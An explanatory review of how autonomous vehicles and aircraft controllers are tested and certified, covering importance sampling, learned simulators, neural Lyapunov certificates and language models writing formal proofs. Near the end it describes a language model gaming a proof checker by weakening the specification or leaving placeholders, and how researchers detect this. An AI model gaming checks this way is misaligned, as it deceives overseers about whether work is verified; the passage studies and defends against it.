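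Suppose a car has two types of crash, each with a natural probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per test, so the true crash rate is 10⁻⁶. The sampler produces the first type in one test in ten, giving each such crash a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and never produces the second. After 10,000 tests, it has produced about 1,000 crashes, and the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true rate. The confidence interval has a reported relative half-width of about 5%, and further tests with this sampler would narrow it without correcting the estimate.

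Giving the second type a tiny probability makes the estimate unbiased, or correct on average over many exercises, but hardly more useful, because testers normally carry out only one. If the sampler leaves the second type at 90% of its natural probability, the chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests is about 0.45%. In more than 99% of such exercises, the estimate is again half the true rate, with a small reported error. In the rest, a single crash with a weight of 1.1 pushes the estimate to over 100 times the true rate.

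Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, showed this kind of failure in simulated overtaking. Their samplers rely on a surrogate, a simple model of the tested car used to predict which manoeuvres will endanger it. When the surrogate drove more cautiously than the tested car, the estimate did not converge to the crash rate from ordinary simulation. The researchers attribute this to the sampler leaving out dangerous situations. Estimates from a sampler based on an equal mix of three surrogates with different driving styles converged correctly for all three tested cars.

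They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the mix to each car during testing, which took 35,000 to 49,000 tests. When the tested car was identical to one of the surrogates, the adjusted mix gave that surrogate 95% of the weight. The adjusted samplers needed 22 to 38% fewer tests than the equal mix, and about 45 times fewer than ordinary simulation. Their proof that the learning converges assumes that the surrogates together flag every state from which the tested car might crash. Testers cannot confirm this in advance for a car whose software they cannot inspect.

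More recent methods learn more of the sampler from the tests themselves. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) updates the surrogate as results come in. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) fits a model of the failure region directly. In one of its examples, a car has to brake behind another. The supposedly safe starting states were calculated assuming braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car brakes at only 3, so it collides from a thin layer of states at the edge of the set. Plain sampling would rarely hit this layer. With samples concentrated there, the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, compared with 1/√n for plain sampling. But the example has only two vehicles, modelled as moving points, and it is unclear whether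 the gain would hold in dense traffic.

### Looking for gaps

If one crash carries most of the total weight, the estimate is unreliable. Testers can check for this with the effective number of crashes, (ΣW)² / ΣW², where W is the weight of each crash. However, neither this measure nor any other calculation based only on the observed crashes can reveal a crash type that never occurred in testing. In the example with two crash types, all the weights are equal, so the effective number of crashes equals the actual number, its highest possible value, even though one type is missing.

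Drawing a fixed share of tests from natural traffic is a better safeguard. With a share of 10%, no weight can exceed 10, and any crash that could happen in natural traffic can still happen in testing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) adds a similar allowance for exploration to its sampler to reduce the effect of errors in the surrogate. But a crash type that the sampler overlooks still appears only at about its natural rate. Testers need about 3/p natural tests to rule out, with 95% confidence, an overlooked type with a rate above p, just as they would without importance sampling. The method therefore reduces the testing needed only for crash types that the sampler covers well.

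Testers can also compare samplers built from different surrogates. Or they can take failures found by an independent search, such as adaptive stress testing, and calculate how probable each one is under q. If a failure is extremely improbable under q, the estimate has probably missed it.

### Conservative Bayesian claims

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian methods let them combine that knowledge with the test results. In the conservative version, they commit to only one prior claim and assume the worst about everything else. Suppose design reviews and proofs make them 90% confident that the failure rate is at most p₀ = 10⁻⁹ per hour, and they want to claim a rate of at most p = 10⁻⁷. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of their belief sits just above 10⁻⁷, where an unsafe system is most likely to pass the tests. With a prior confidence of θ,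 their confidence after t hours without a failure is then at least

θe^(−p₀t) / (θe^(−p₀t) + (1 − θ)e^(−pt))

For θ = 0.9, this reaches 95% after about 7.5 million hours, a quarter of the 30 million that plain testing requires. For θ = 0.5, the saving almost disappears. Prior knowledge therefore reduces the testing needed, but not by the orders of magnitude that the strictest targets would need. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

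The same caution applies to a learned sampler. If engineers are only 90% sure that it covers every important type of crash, and they have no other evidence to bound how often the missing types occur, they cannot be more than 90% confident in an upper limit on the crash rate based on its estimate, even if the reported interval is narrow.

### The assumed model of human traffic

Importance sampling takes the natural probabilities P(x) as given. If real drivers cut in sharply twice as often as the model assumes, the true rate of crashes from cutting in is about twice the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the error. *TeraSim* (2025) argues that a crash rate is meaningful only if the simulated traffic has the same distribution as real driving, a condition that a fixed list of test scenarios does not meet.

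A crash rate estimated in simulation depends heavily on what the simulation includes. In the basic experiment of Feng and colleagues, the rate works out at 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per mile, a third of the rate they give for average US drivers. This doesn't show that the simulated car was three times as safe as a person, because it drove only on a highway and the study did not model conditions such as weather.

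Recorded driving is also least informative about the behaviour that causes crashes, because that behaviour is so rare in the recordings. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash at any given moment between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, and proposes using near misses as additional evidence. Near misses are much more common than crashes, but using them requires a model of how often a near miss would have become a crash.

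*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) acknowledges that dangerous events in naturalistic simulations may not occur at realistic rates. It therefore gives the simulated drivers explicit human errors and adjusts the frequency of each error until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. This assumes that the crashes caused by an error increase in proportion to its frequency. The assumption would fail for crashes that require two errors at once, since doubling the frequency of both would roughly quadruple such crashes. Matching the statistics for crashes between human drivers also doesn't show that the simulated drivers respond realistically to a driverless car.

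Zhu, Sidhu and Redmill (2024) point out in *Training Adversarial yet Safe Agent to Characterize Safety Performance* that traffic changes as automated cars join it. They train another car to drive as aggressively as it can without causing a collision. They then judge the tested car by how much aggression it can handle, not by an estimated failure rate. In one test, the other car learned to brake harder in front of a controller with a minimum gap of 20 metres than in front of one with 10 metres, so the method ranked the more cautious controller as safer. The ranking does not depend on how common aggressive driving is, but for that reason a regulator cannot derive a crash rate from it.

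## Testing inside learned simulators

Most of the simulated cars and aircraft described so far received positions and speeds as numbers. A system that steers by camera needs images that reflect what it has just done, which recorded video can't supply. If the car under test brakes earlier than the car that made the recording, the next frame shows the road from the wrong place, and a recorded car behind may drive straight through the tested car.

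*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) treats the camera as a function h(s, ξ), where s is the state, such as an aircraft's position and heading, and ξ is everything else that affects the image, such as lighting and weather. The controller turns the image into an action, the equations of motion give the next state, and the loop repeats. Nobody can write down a formula for h, so researchers train a network g(s, z) to produce an image from the state and a few extra numbers z, called latents, which stand in for ξ.

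Such a network is a learned simulator, a model fitted to data and used in place of sensors, traffic or the physical world during testing. The simulated traffic that Feng and colleagues built from recorded driving is another.

### A generative network in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used a learned camera to prove something about a taxiing aircraft. (Sydney Katz led this study, and Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) A Cessna 208B rolls down a runway at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. A network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline, p, and how far its heading is off, θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle:

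φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) wanted to show that an aircraft never leaves the runway and ends up near the centre. They used the flight simulator X-Plane to render 10,000 images along a 200-metre stretch. They list the simplifications that made the proof feasible, including shrinking the colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16.

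Even 128 pixels are too many for closed-loop verifiers that divide the input space into cells. A runway also can't be defined in pixels, just as a pedestrian can't. Katz and colleagues solved both problems with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image from p, θ and two latents, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish generated images from those in the training set. The latents were meant to capture differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

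Verifiers could not handle the original generator, so the researchers trained a simpler four-layer network to imitate it. Joining this network to the controller gave a single network with four inputs. The researchers divided the range of p and θ into 16,384 cells (128 × 128). For each cell, a verifier calculated the smallest and largest steering angles that any state in the cell and any latents could produce. The researchers then used the equations of motion to find all the cells the aircraft might reach next.

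The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is fairly small. It was inconclusive for starts near the edge with the nose pointing outwards, where the aircraft probably has no time to turn. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region around the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

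As in the competition benchmark with an image generator, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, not those X-Plane renders, let alone those from a real camera. With p and θ fixed, two latents can produce only a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, so nearly every real image lies at least slightly off it.

Katz and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce for the same state, with a distance of one equal to turning one pixel from white to black. They compared generators with this measure and found one that had learned to draw only the gaps between the centreline dashes. A proof with that generator would have been valid, and probably easier, since there would have been less variety to cover. The researchers also reduced variety, though less severely, by narrowing the range of the latents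 from ±1 to ±0.8 because the extremes produced odd-looking images. They reported that this did little harm to the distances.

### Better proofs and better images

Later work improved the verification faster than it improved the generated images. In one emergency-braking benchmark, a car has to stop before it reaches an obstacle, and a GAN generates the camera images. Cai and colleagues did not determine whether 38% of the 10,000 combinations of distance and speed were safe. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all 10,000, proving 6,536 safe and finding collisions in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

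The GAN behind this complete result reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses its structure. Its images scored 0.449 against held-out frames on a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues built an alternative whose latent inputs are physical quantities, so that a proof covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of latent values with no physical meaning. This model has 30,000 parameters, a fourteenth as many as the GAN, and scored 0.713.

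For colour images, a similar model scored 0.823, and the researchers have so far decided about 82% of the combinations. To do this, they replaced the network that estimates distance from the images with one that is easier to verify but makes more than twice the error. They trained and tested their camera models on frames from a driving simulator, and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects these models to a real camera.

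### What the companies report

Developers of driverless cars use learned simulators on a far larger scale, for testing rather than proof. One approach, neural reconstruction, starts from a recorded drive. A common form, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of soft-edged coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. The software can then render the scene from places where the camera never was. Waymo (2026), which operates driverless taxis in US cities, notes that the images break down if the simulated route strays too far from the recorded one.

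A generative world model learns from many drives how scenes look and change, and produces new video. *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one from Wayve, a British developer. The model takes the car's own motion, the arrangement of other road users, the weather and the road layout, and generates matching video for several cameras. Waymo built its version on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo's version also generates readings for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

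Waymo calls the results "hyper-realistic", but its announcement gives no figure for how closely the software's behaviour in these scenes matches its behaviour on the road. Wayve makes a stronger claim for its next model, GAIA-3. According to the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, early studies found that simulated tests closely mirror real driving results, and that the share of synthetic tests rejected fell fivefold. EVMagz reports that Wayve and the University of Warwick are studying whether such models are good enough for formal safety evaluation, in a government-funded project.

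*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares a generative world model with NuRec, reconstruction software from the chip maker NVIDIA. Four types of driving policy drove through 501 scenes of 20 seconds each, and their ranking by number of incidents was the same in both simulators. A second NVIDIA paper, *Instant NuRec* (2026), reports the same agreement for five policies between NuRec and a faster version of it.

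These results compare one simulator with another. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* argues that NuRec is a good substitute for reality because the test counts an incident only if the car is within four metres of the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. But that rule leaves out incidents in which the car strays further. Agreement on how the policies rank is also weak evidence about safety, since a simulator that missed half of every policy's collisions would still rank the policies correctly. A correct ranking may be enough for a developer choosing between two versions of its software, but a regulator needs to know the number of collisions.

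All of these findings come from the companies themselves. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research and policy, concludes in an issue brief that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers evaluating a world model for safety-critical use.

### Comparing behaviour on matched runs

A simulated image can look right to a person and still make a network steer differently than it would in reality, while an obvious visual flaw may have no effect. The more relevant test is to run the same system in the same situation in reality and in simulation, and compare its behavior. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two errors this can reveal. A simulator gives false confidence if it does not reproduce failures that happen in reality, and false alarms if it produces failures that don't.

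One review covered 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 132 compared the two directly, though the review counted recorded data as reality. Only 61 measured more than one of the things that could differ (the sensor data, the system's behaviour, the vehicle's motion and the safety outcome). It is therefore often unclear whether a difference in the images would change the result of a test.

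The easiest behavioural comparison is open-loop. Researchers give a planner a real image and its simulated copy, then compare the two planned paths without driving either. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that two planners' scores differed by only about 1% between real images and its own reconstructions. *DecoupleGS* (2026), which presents a competing simulator, ran a similar test with another planner, UniAD. The average error of UniAD's planned path was 0.76 metres on real images, 0.82 metres with DecoupleGS and 1.15 metres with RealEngine, which is about 50% higher than on real images.

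The two papers used different planners and different measures, so both results may be correct. But a simulator's fidelity evidently depends on which driving system is tested in it, and each paper's simulator did well in that paper's own test. In the DecoupleGS test, UniAD did worse in all four simulators than on real images, which is a safer error than overstating its performance.

Small differences can build up in a closed loop. *Cam2Sim* (2026) found that, in closed-loop tests, images made by Gaussian splatting brought a car's behaviour closer to real reference runs than a standard simulator's graphics did.

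*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) gives the clearest numbers on failures. The researchers built a small car with a camera and a depth sensor, and an indoor track with obstacles, then copied both in a game engine. They tested two driving systems. One was a single network that steers from camera images, and the other had separate parts for detecting obstacles from depth data, planning a path and following it. They also tested two mixtures of simulation and reality. In one, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, software drew virtual objects into the real sensor data. The table gives the share of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

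| Driving system and track | Reality | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either system, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
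| Modular system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Full simulation gave a false alarm in the second row and false confidence in the third and fourth. The numbers are so small that a split as uneven as four failures in eight against none would occur roughly 8% of the time even if the modular system's true failure rate were the same in simulation as in reality. But when the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, it stopped failing in reality too, so the failures came from perception errors that the simulator had not reproduced.

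The simulated car also turned inaccurately, which better images would not have fixed. Its turning radius was about 45% too small on left turns but off by only about 14% on right turns, perhaps because someone had calibrated the model on right turns.

The method carries over to learned simulators, but the failure counts do not, because this simulator was a conventional one and learned simulators should produce more realistic images. Matched failure counts for a full-size car in a learned simulator and on real roads would be much better evidence than a shared ranking.

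### Where the simulator knows least

Recorded driving contains few of the rare and dangerous situations for which engineers most want a simulator. Suppose a learned simulator reproduces a system's behaviour in 99.9% of scenes, and the system fails on the road in one scene in 100,000. The simulator's errors are then a hundred times as common as the system's failures, so the simulator could miss every failure and still be right in 99.9% of scenes.

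Waymo uses Genie 3, whose training videos cover far more than driving, to simulate things its cars may never have encountered, such as an elephant. This is a reasonable way to get a plausible picture, but it is less convincing for lidar. Ordinary video contains no laser readings, so Waymo had to teach the model to infer them. Without a recording of how its lidar responds to a tornado, nobody can check whether the generated readings for one are right.

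Learned simulators also have difficulty with unusual combinations of familiar conditions. The University of York explains that a predictive model may learn that poor visibility goes with a higher risk of collision, while safety assurance requires knowing what happens if visibility gets worse and nothing else changes. In recorded driving, for instance, thick fog usually comes with slow traffic. A model trained on these recordings has few examples of thick fog with fast traffic, so when asked to generate both, it may thin the fog to match the speed.

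A search for failures makes a learned simulator's errors a bigger problem, because it looks for any input that makes the system fail, and a badly generated image may do so more easily than a hard but realistic one. Engineers can inspect the reported failures and discard the unrealistic ones. They cannot check for real failures that do not appear in the simulator, because the search does not report them.

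### Bounding the difference

One reply is to limit how much the simulator's errors can matter. In the taxiing example, suppose that replacing a generated image with the real one for the same state never changes the network's estimate of p by more than a, or of θ by more than b. The steering angle then changes by at most

0.74a + 0.44b

A verifier can widen the steering range of every cell by this amount and repeat the analysis. If the aircraft still stays on the runway, the proof also covers real images. However, no finite set of photographs can establish a and b for all real images.

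Conformal prediction can give a lower bound on the probability that an aircraft stays on the runway, in place of a guarantee that it never leaves. Engineers would taxi a real aircraft, say, 99 times and score each run by the largest amount by which any steering command fell outside the range that the verifier had calculated for that state. Let q be the 95th smallest score. If the next run comes from the same conditions as the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100, so it is no higher than q with a probability of at least 95%. If the proof still works with every range widened by q, the next run stays on the runway with a probability of at least 95%, assuming that the equations of motion are right and the run begins from a state the proof covers.

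This requires no assumptions about how the simulator's errors are distributed, which is an advantage for a component nobody fully understands. But for a probability of 1 − α, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 real runs. A risk of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 runs, so very small risks again require very long testing. Runs in sunshine also don't support any claim about snow.

### Choosing what to repeat on a track

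Track tests can target the situations where the simulator's accuracy is most in doubt. In a study that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, Fremont and others specified scenarios in simulation and then ran matching ones with a real vehicle. Drawing virtual objects into real sensor data makes such tests safer, and in the small-car experiments it reproduced the real failure counts in every comparison.

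Testers who repeat only the failures found in simulation, because each might be a defect worth fixing, can miss failures that occur only on the real system. In the small-car experiments, they would have repeated the camera network's run past the hard obstacles, where the simulated failure turned out to be a false alarm, but not the two cases in which the real car failed and the simulated one did not.

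Engineers therefore have to use some track time on scenarios that the system passed in simulation. If they pick 300 of these at random and the real car passes them all, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the simulated passes would be failures in the real car. They will probably find more errors if they instead pick scenarios that look suspect, such as those with unusual weather or those where two simulators give different results, but they then can't make that statistical claim. Neither method helps with scenarios that no track can stage, such as Waymo's tornado.

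## Learned proofs and certificates with an independent checker

An error in a learned simulator can directly affect a test result. When a learned tool proposes a proof, however, a separate program can check the proof before anyone relies on it. If that checker is sound, it won't accept a proof of a false statement, regardless of how the tool produced it. A badly trained tool wastes time because the checker rejects most of its proposals.

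Using an independent checker works well when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding the prime factors of 8,633 by dividing by each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, while checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. A neural network that guesses well but is often wrong can therefore search for the proof, and a slower, more rigorous program can check it.

The learned model usually generates a candidate certificate for machines that move and a candidate written proof for software. A certificate is a function whose properties, once checked, imply that a system is stable or safe.

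### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A Lyapunov function V gives every state of a system a number, much like the height of a ball rolling in a bowl. It is zero at the target state (a drone hovering in place, say), positive everywhere else, and falls along every motion. If the system follows dx/dt = f(x), then V changes at the rate

dV/dt = ∇V(x) · f(x)

The condition depends only on the current state, so a checker can test it without solving the equations of motion. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system eventually reaches the target.

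Take the system dx/dt = −x + x³, with its target at 0, and propose V = x². Then

dV/dt = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²)

This is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, so V falls there. At x = 1.2 it is about +1.27, so V rises and the state moves away from the target. V therefore certifies the region |x| < 1, but not the whole line.

With two or more state variables, a motion can leave a box even if V falls everywhere in it. Engineers therefore usually certify the set of states where V is below some level c, chosen so that the whole set fits inside the box. No motion can leave this set, because V would have to rise to c.

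A barrier function B is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state, and the system can never move from a state where B is negative to one where it is positive. Suppose the same system starts with |x| ≤ 0.5 and is unsafe when |x| ≥ 0.9. Then B = x² − 0.64 has the right signs. It is zero at |x| = 0.8, where dB/dt is about −0.46, so the system always moves back inwards from there and never becomes unsafe.

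For two aircraft, the unsafe states would be near mid-air collisions. A valid barrier function would prove that no encounter in the starting set leads to one, without following millions of possible advisory sequences. Engineers can also use barrier functions to filter a controller's commands in real time.

### Training on counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a neural network to serve as V, and adjusted the controller at the same time. An earlier neural method had checked the conditions only at sampled states. Chang and colleagues also used samples for training, where they minimised the average of

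max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, dV/dt) + V(0)²

This is zero if no sampled state violates the conditions, but states between the samples may still violate them. The researchers therefore used dReal, a solver for formulas over real numbers, to search the whole region, except for a tiny ball around the target, for a state where V is not positive or does not fall. If dReal found one, they added it to the training set and resumed training. The loop ended when dReal proved that no such state was left.

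The one-dimensional system shows how this works if a motor adds a control term −kx. The decrease condition becomes

dV/dt = −2x²(1 + k − x²) < 0

Suppose the engineers want to certify |x| < 1.5 and training starts with k = 0. The solver returns x = 1.2 as a counterexample, and training raises k to 0.5. V now falls for |x| up to 1.22, so the solver returns x = 1.4. Training raises k to 1.3, V falls for |x| up to 1.52, and the solver finds no more counterexamples. Only the controller changes in this example, but the real method also changes the network for V.

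dReal sometimes returns a state that only comes close to violating a condition. This does no harm, because the state simply becomes another training example. What matters is that dReal never misses a real violation.

### From pendulums to drones

Chang and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems with two to six state variables, including an upright pendulum and a ducted-fan aircraft in hover. They report regions of attraction 300 to 600% larger than those of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller designed for a linear approximation of the system near the target.

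For the pendulum, they also compared their method with sum-of-squares optimisation, a classical method that searches for a polynomial V. The polynomial certified an ellipse 1.75 by 1.2 units across, while the learned function was valid up to 6 units from the target. But in their simulations, motions escaped from the polynomial's region, although the polynomial had passed the solver's check. A valid certificate rules this out, so the comparison is doubtful. For the ducted fan and a two-link robot, they relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical trouble in the solver, so those two proofs are weaker than they appear.

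*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks for the controller, the Lyapunov function V and the model of the robot's motion. Because all the networks use ReLU-like units, a solver can check the Lyapunov conditions exactly by working through the cases in which units are on or off. Training took up to three hours for a pendulum, a day for a drone moving in a vertical plane (six state variables) and three days for a drone in three dimensions (twelve).

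They then simulated the planar drone from 10,000 random starting states. It reached its target 9,996 times with the learned controller and 8,078 times with LQR. LQR often failed because it commanded more thrust than the motors could produce, whereas the learned controller had been trained to stay within that limit. The simulations are evidence of good performance, but the proof covers only a smaller region.

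These early methods required V to fall throughout the box and then certified the largest set {V < c} that fits inside it. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) showed how much of the converging region this can leave out. In its example, two state variables shrink by a tenth at each step, and V is the squared distance from the target. Every motion that starts in a square box stays in it and converges, but the older method certifies only the largest circle inside the square, which is 79% of its area. In eight dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill less than 2% of the box.

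Their checker instead accepts a state if V falls and the next state is still in the box, or if the state lies outside the region they want to certify. This made a proof possible for the planar drone, where they had always found violations under the older condition. During training they searched for counterexamples with a fast gradient method, which cannot prove that none exist, and they ran the sound verifier, α,β-CROWN, only at the end.

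| System | Variables | Time for the final check |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, controller sees only the angle | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Planar drone | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Planar drone holding its height, controller sees only six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

When the controller cannot see the whole state, a third network estimates it, and the errors in that estimate count as extra variables.

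Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, enlarged the certified regions further. They trained V to approach 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction, which let them choose training states from both sides of that edge. They report regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. In six dimensions, the upper figure is equivalent to making a region only about 7.3 times as wide in every direction. On the systems they could verify, checking was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. The developers of α,β-CROWN say in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that a newer technique can further cut the running time for Lyapunov proofs by more than half.

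Newer studies still mostly concern small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for levitating an iron ball, a system with three state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification "the main challenge" in training neural Lyapunov functions, because interval bounds are often useless on large regions and general-purpose solvers do not scale. The twelve-variable drone from 2021 is the largest system in these experiments, and its certificate applies only to a rough model of the drone.

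### Language models as proof writers

In software, an invariant serves much the same purpose as a barrier function. It is a statement that holds when the program starts and that every step preserves. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at each step, and the requirement is that it never equals 5. A checker cannot verify this requirement step by step, because a counter at 3 satisfies it and then moves to 5. The checker can instead verify the stronger statement that the counter is even, since 0 is even and every step preserves evenness. This implies the requirement because 5 is odd.

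Experts take a long time to find such statements and write the rest of a proof. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code, spent about 20 person-years on the original proof that the code matches its specification. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, and they have to maintain and extend it as the kernel changes.

Language models can now write much of this kind of proof. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) collects 849 tasks from eight systems written in Rust, including an operating system and a memory allocator. Each task is a function with a specification, and the model has to add a proof that the checker, Verus, accepts. The table shows the results when each model worked inside a general coding agent and could run Verus without limit.

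| Model | Tasks proved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 3.3 minutes | $0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 3.7 minutes | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 9.2 minutes | $6.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 7.2 minutes | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | 15.3 minutes | $13.70 |

Verus accepted fewer proofs from o4-mini than from Opus 4.5, but the ones it accepted are just as good. Even the stronger models needed trial and error, and Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct proof on the first attempt in only 3% of tasks. All five models date from 2025, so newer ones can probably do better than the table shows.

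Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from the operating system Atmosphere, whose code was not yet public when the experiments began, so memorised proofs don't explain the results. In an operating system project, the models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had not yet finished.

The tasks give the models a lot of help, however. Human experts had already divided many of the proofs into smaller statements, called lemmas, which the models could use without proving. On the 460 tasks with such lemmas, removing them reduced Opus 4.5's success rate from 92% to 87% and raised its average cost to $52. Without lemmas, it proved only 41% of the tasks in the hardest project, which manages computer clusters, at $96 per task. Many proofs in that project depend on strengthening a statement until every step preserves it, as with the even counter, and the models were poor at this.

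Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small model that engineers can run on their own computers. It wrote complete proofs that the proof checker Isabelle accepted for 52% of 660 theorems from seL4. The best earlier result was 27%, from GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The training data excluded the proofs of the test theorems but included other seL4 proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) combines a similar model with fixed rules that repair mistakes in the proof steps the model proposes.

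Success rates also vary with the checker. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models received a specification and had to write the program and its proof. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The Verus rate is much lower than Opus 4.5's 94%, but the tasks and models differed, and the models in the vericoding benchmark got far less feedback from the checker.

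None of these tasks comes from flight or vehicle control software. The operating system results are the most relevant, because controllers often have to run on an operating system. But proving an operating system correct doesn't show that the controller running on it is safe.

### What the checker takes for granted

A checker tests a certificate against a model of the system's motion, and the model may be wrong. For the twelve-variable drone, Dai and colleagues approximated the equations of motion with a neural network, and the verifier could not handle one large enough to be accurate. When they simulated the drone with the original equations, V sometimes rose, although they had proved that it always falls under the network's approximation. The simulated drone still reached its target, but the certificate did not guarantee that it would.

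A proof can allow for such errors if engineers know how large they can be. If the model's rate of change is off by at most e, then dV/dt is off by at most |∇V| · e. Suppose the model dx/dt = −x + x³ is off by up to 0.1. Then V = x² still falls whenever |x| is between 0.11 and 0.94. A motion that starts with |x| below 0.94 gets to within 0.11 of the target and stays there, but the proof no longer shows that it reaches the target. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) uses this kind of argument to transfer a certificate from a learned model to the true system. Its theorem relies on the existence of a sufficiently accurate network, so engineers still have to show that theirs is accurate enough.

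A checker also doesn't establish whether the statement it has proved is useful. A Lyapunov function that certifies only a tiny region around the target is valid but nearly useless, and training can shrink the region because a smaller one has fewer counterexamples. Li and colleagues warn that the region can collapse this way if all the training states lie outside it.

A language model can similarly make a proof easier by weakening the statement. Suppose the requirement is that an aircraft never gets the advisory "clear of conflict" while an intruder is close ahead and approaching. If the model adds the assumption that the intruder is flying away, the statement covers no encounters, because no intruder can be both approaching and flying away. The statement is then true of any software, and the checker correctly accepts the proof. Isabelle also has placeholder commands that let a user leave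 part of a proof unfinished.

Both kinds of cheating are easy to detect if a person has written the specification and nobody else can change it. Zhang and colleagues counted a proof only if it contained no placeholders, and Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues used a program that checks whether the model has altered the task. If the model writes the specification too, a person has to read it and decide whether it expresses what they want. This is a lot of work, since the tasks in *VeruSAGE-Bench* average 498 lines of specification, and those from the hardest project average about 2,000.

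The checker may also contain errors. Yang, Dai and colleagues found that the checking code in an earlier study had skipped parts of the region it was supposed to cover. After they corrected the code, the method could no longer certify the study's system, a simplified aircraft with six state variables. They also cite reports that Chang and colleagues' work contains errors and is difficult to reproduce for systems with more than two state variables. Like the false proofs in the verifier competition, such mistakes can remain hidden until somebody checks the result another way.

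Isabelle is easier to trust than Verus or the neural network verifiers because it passes every step of a proof through a small core program, which experts can examine closely. The others rely on much larger programs, so more code has to be correct.

### When no proof turns up

A rejected certificate doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Consider a weight on a spring with friction, at position x and moving at velocity v:

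dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −x − v

Friction brings the weight to rest from any starting state. But if the learner proposes V = x² + v², then dV/dt = −2v², which is zero whenever v = 0. At x = 1 and v = 0, V is not falling, so a checker correctly rejects the proposal. A better proposal is V = 3x² + 2xv + 2v², for which dV/dt = −2x² − 2v². This derivative is negative everywhere except at the target, which proves that the system is stable.

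The state x = 1, v = 0 is a counterexample to the first proposal, but the system behaves correctly there. Engineers can simulate the system from a counterexample to see whether it actually fails. The earlier system does fail from x = 1.2, because its state moves away from the target.

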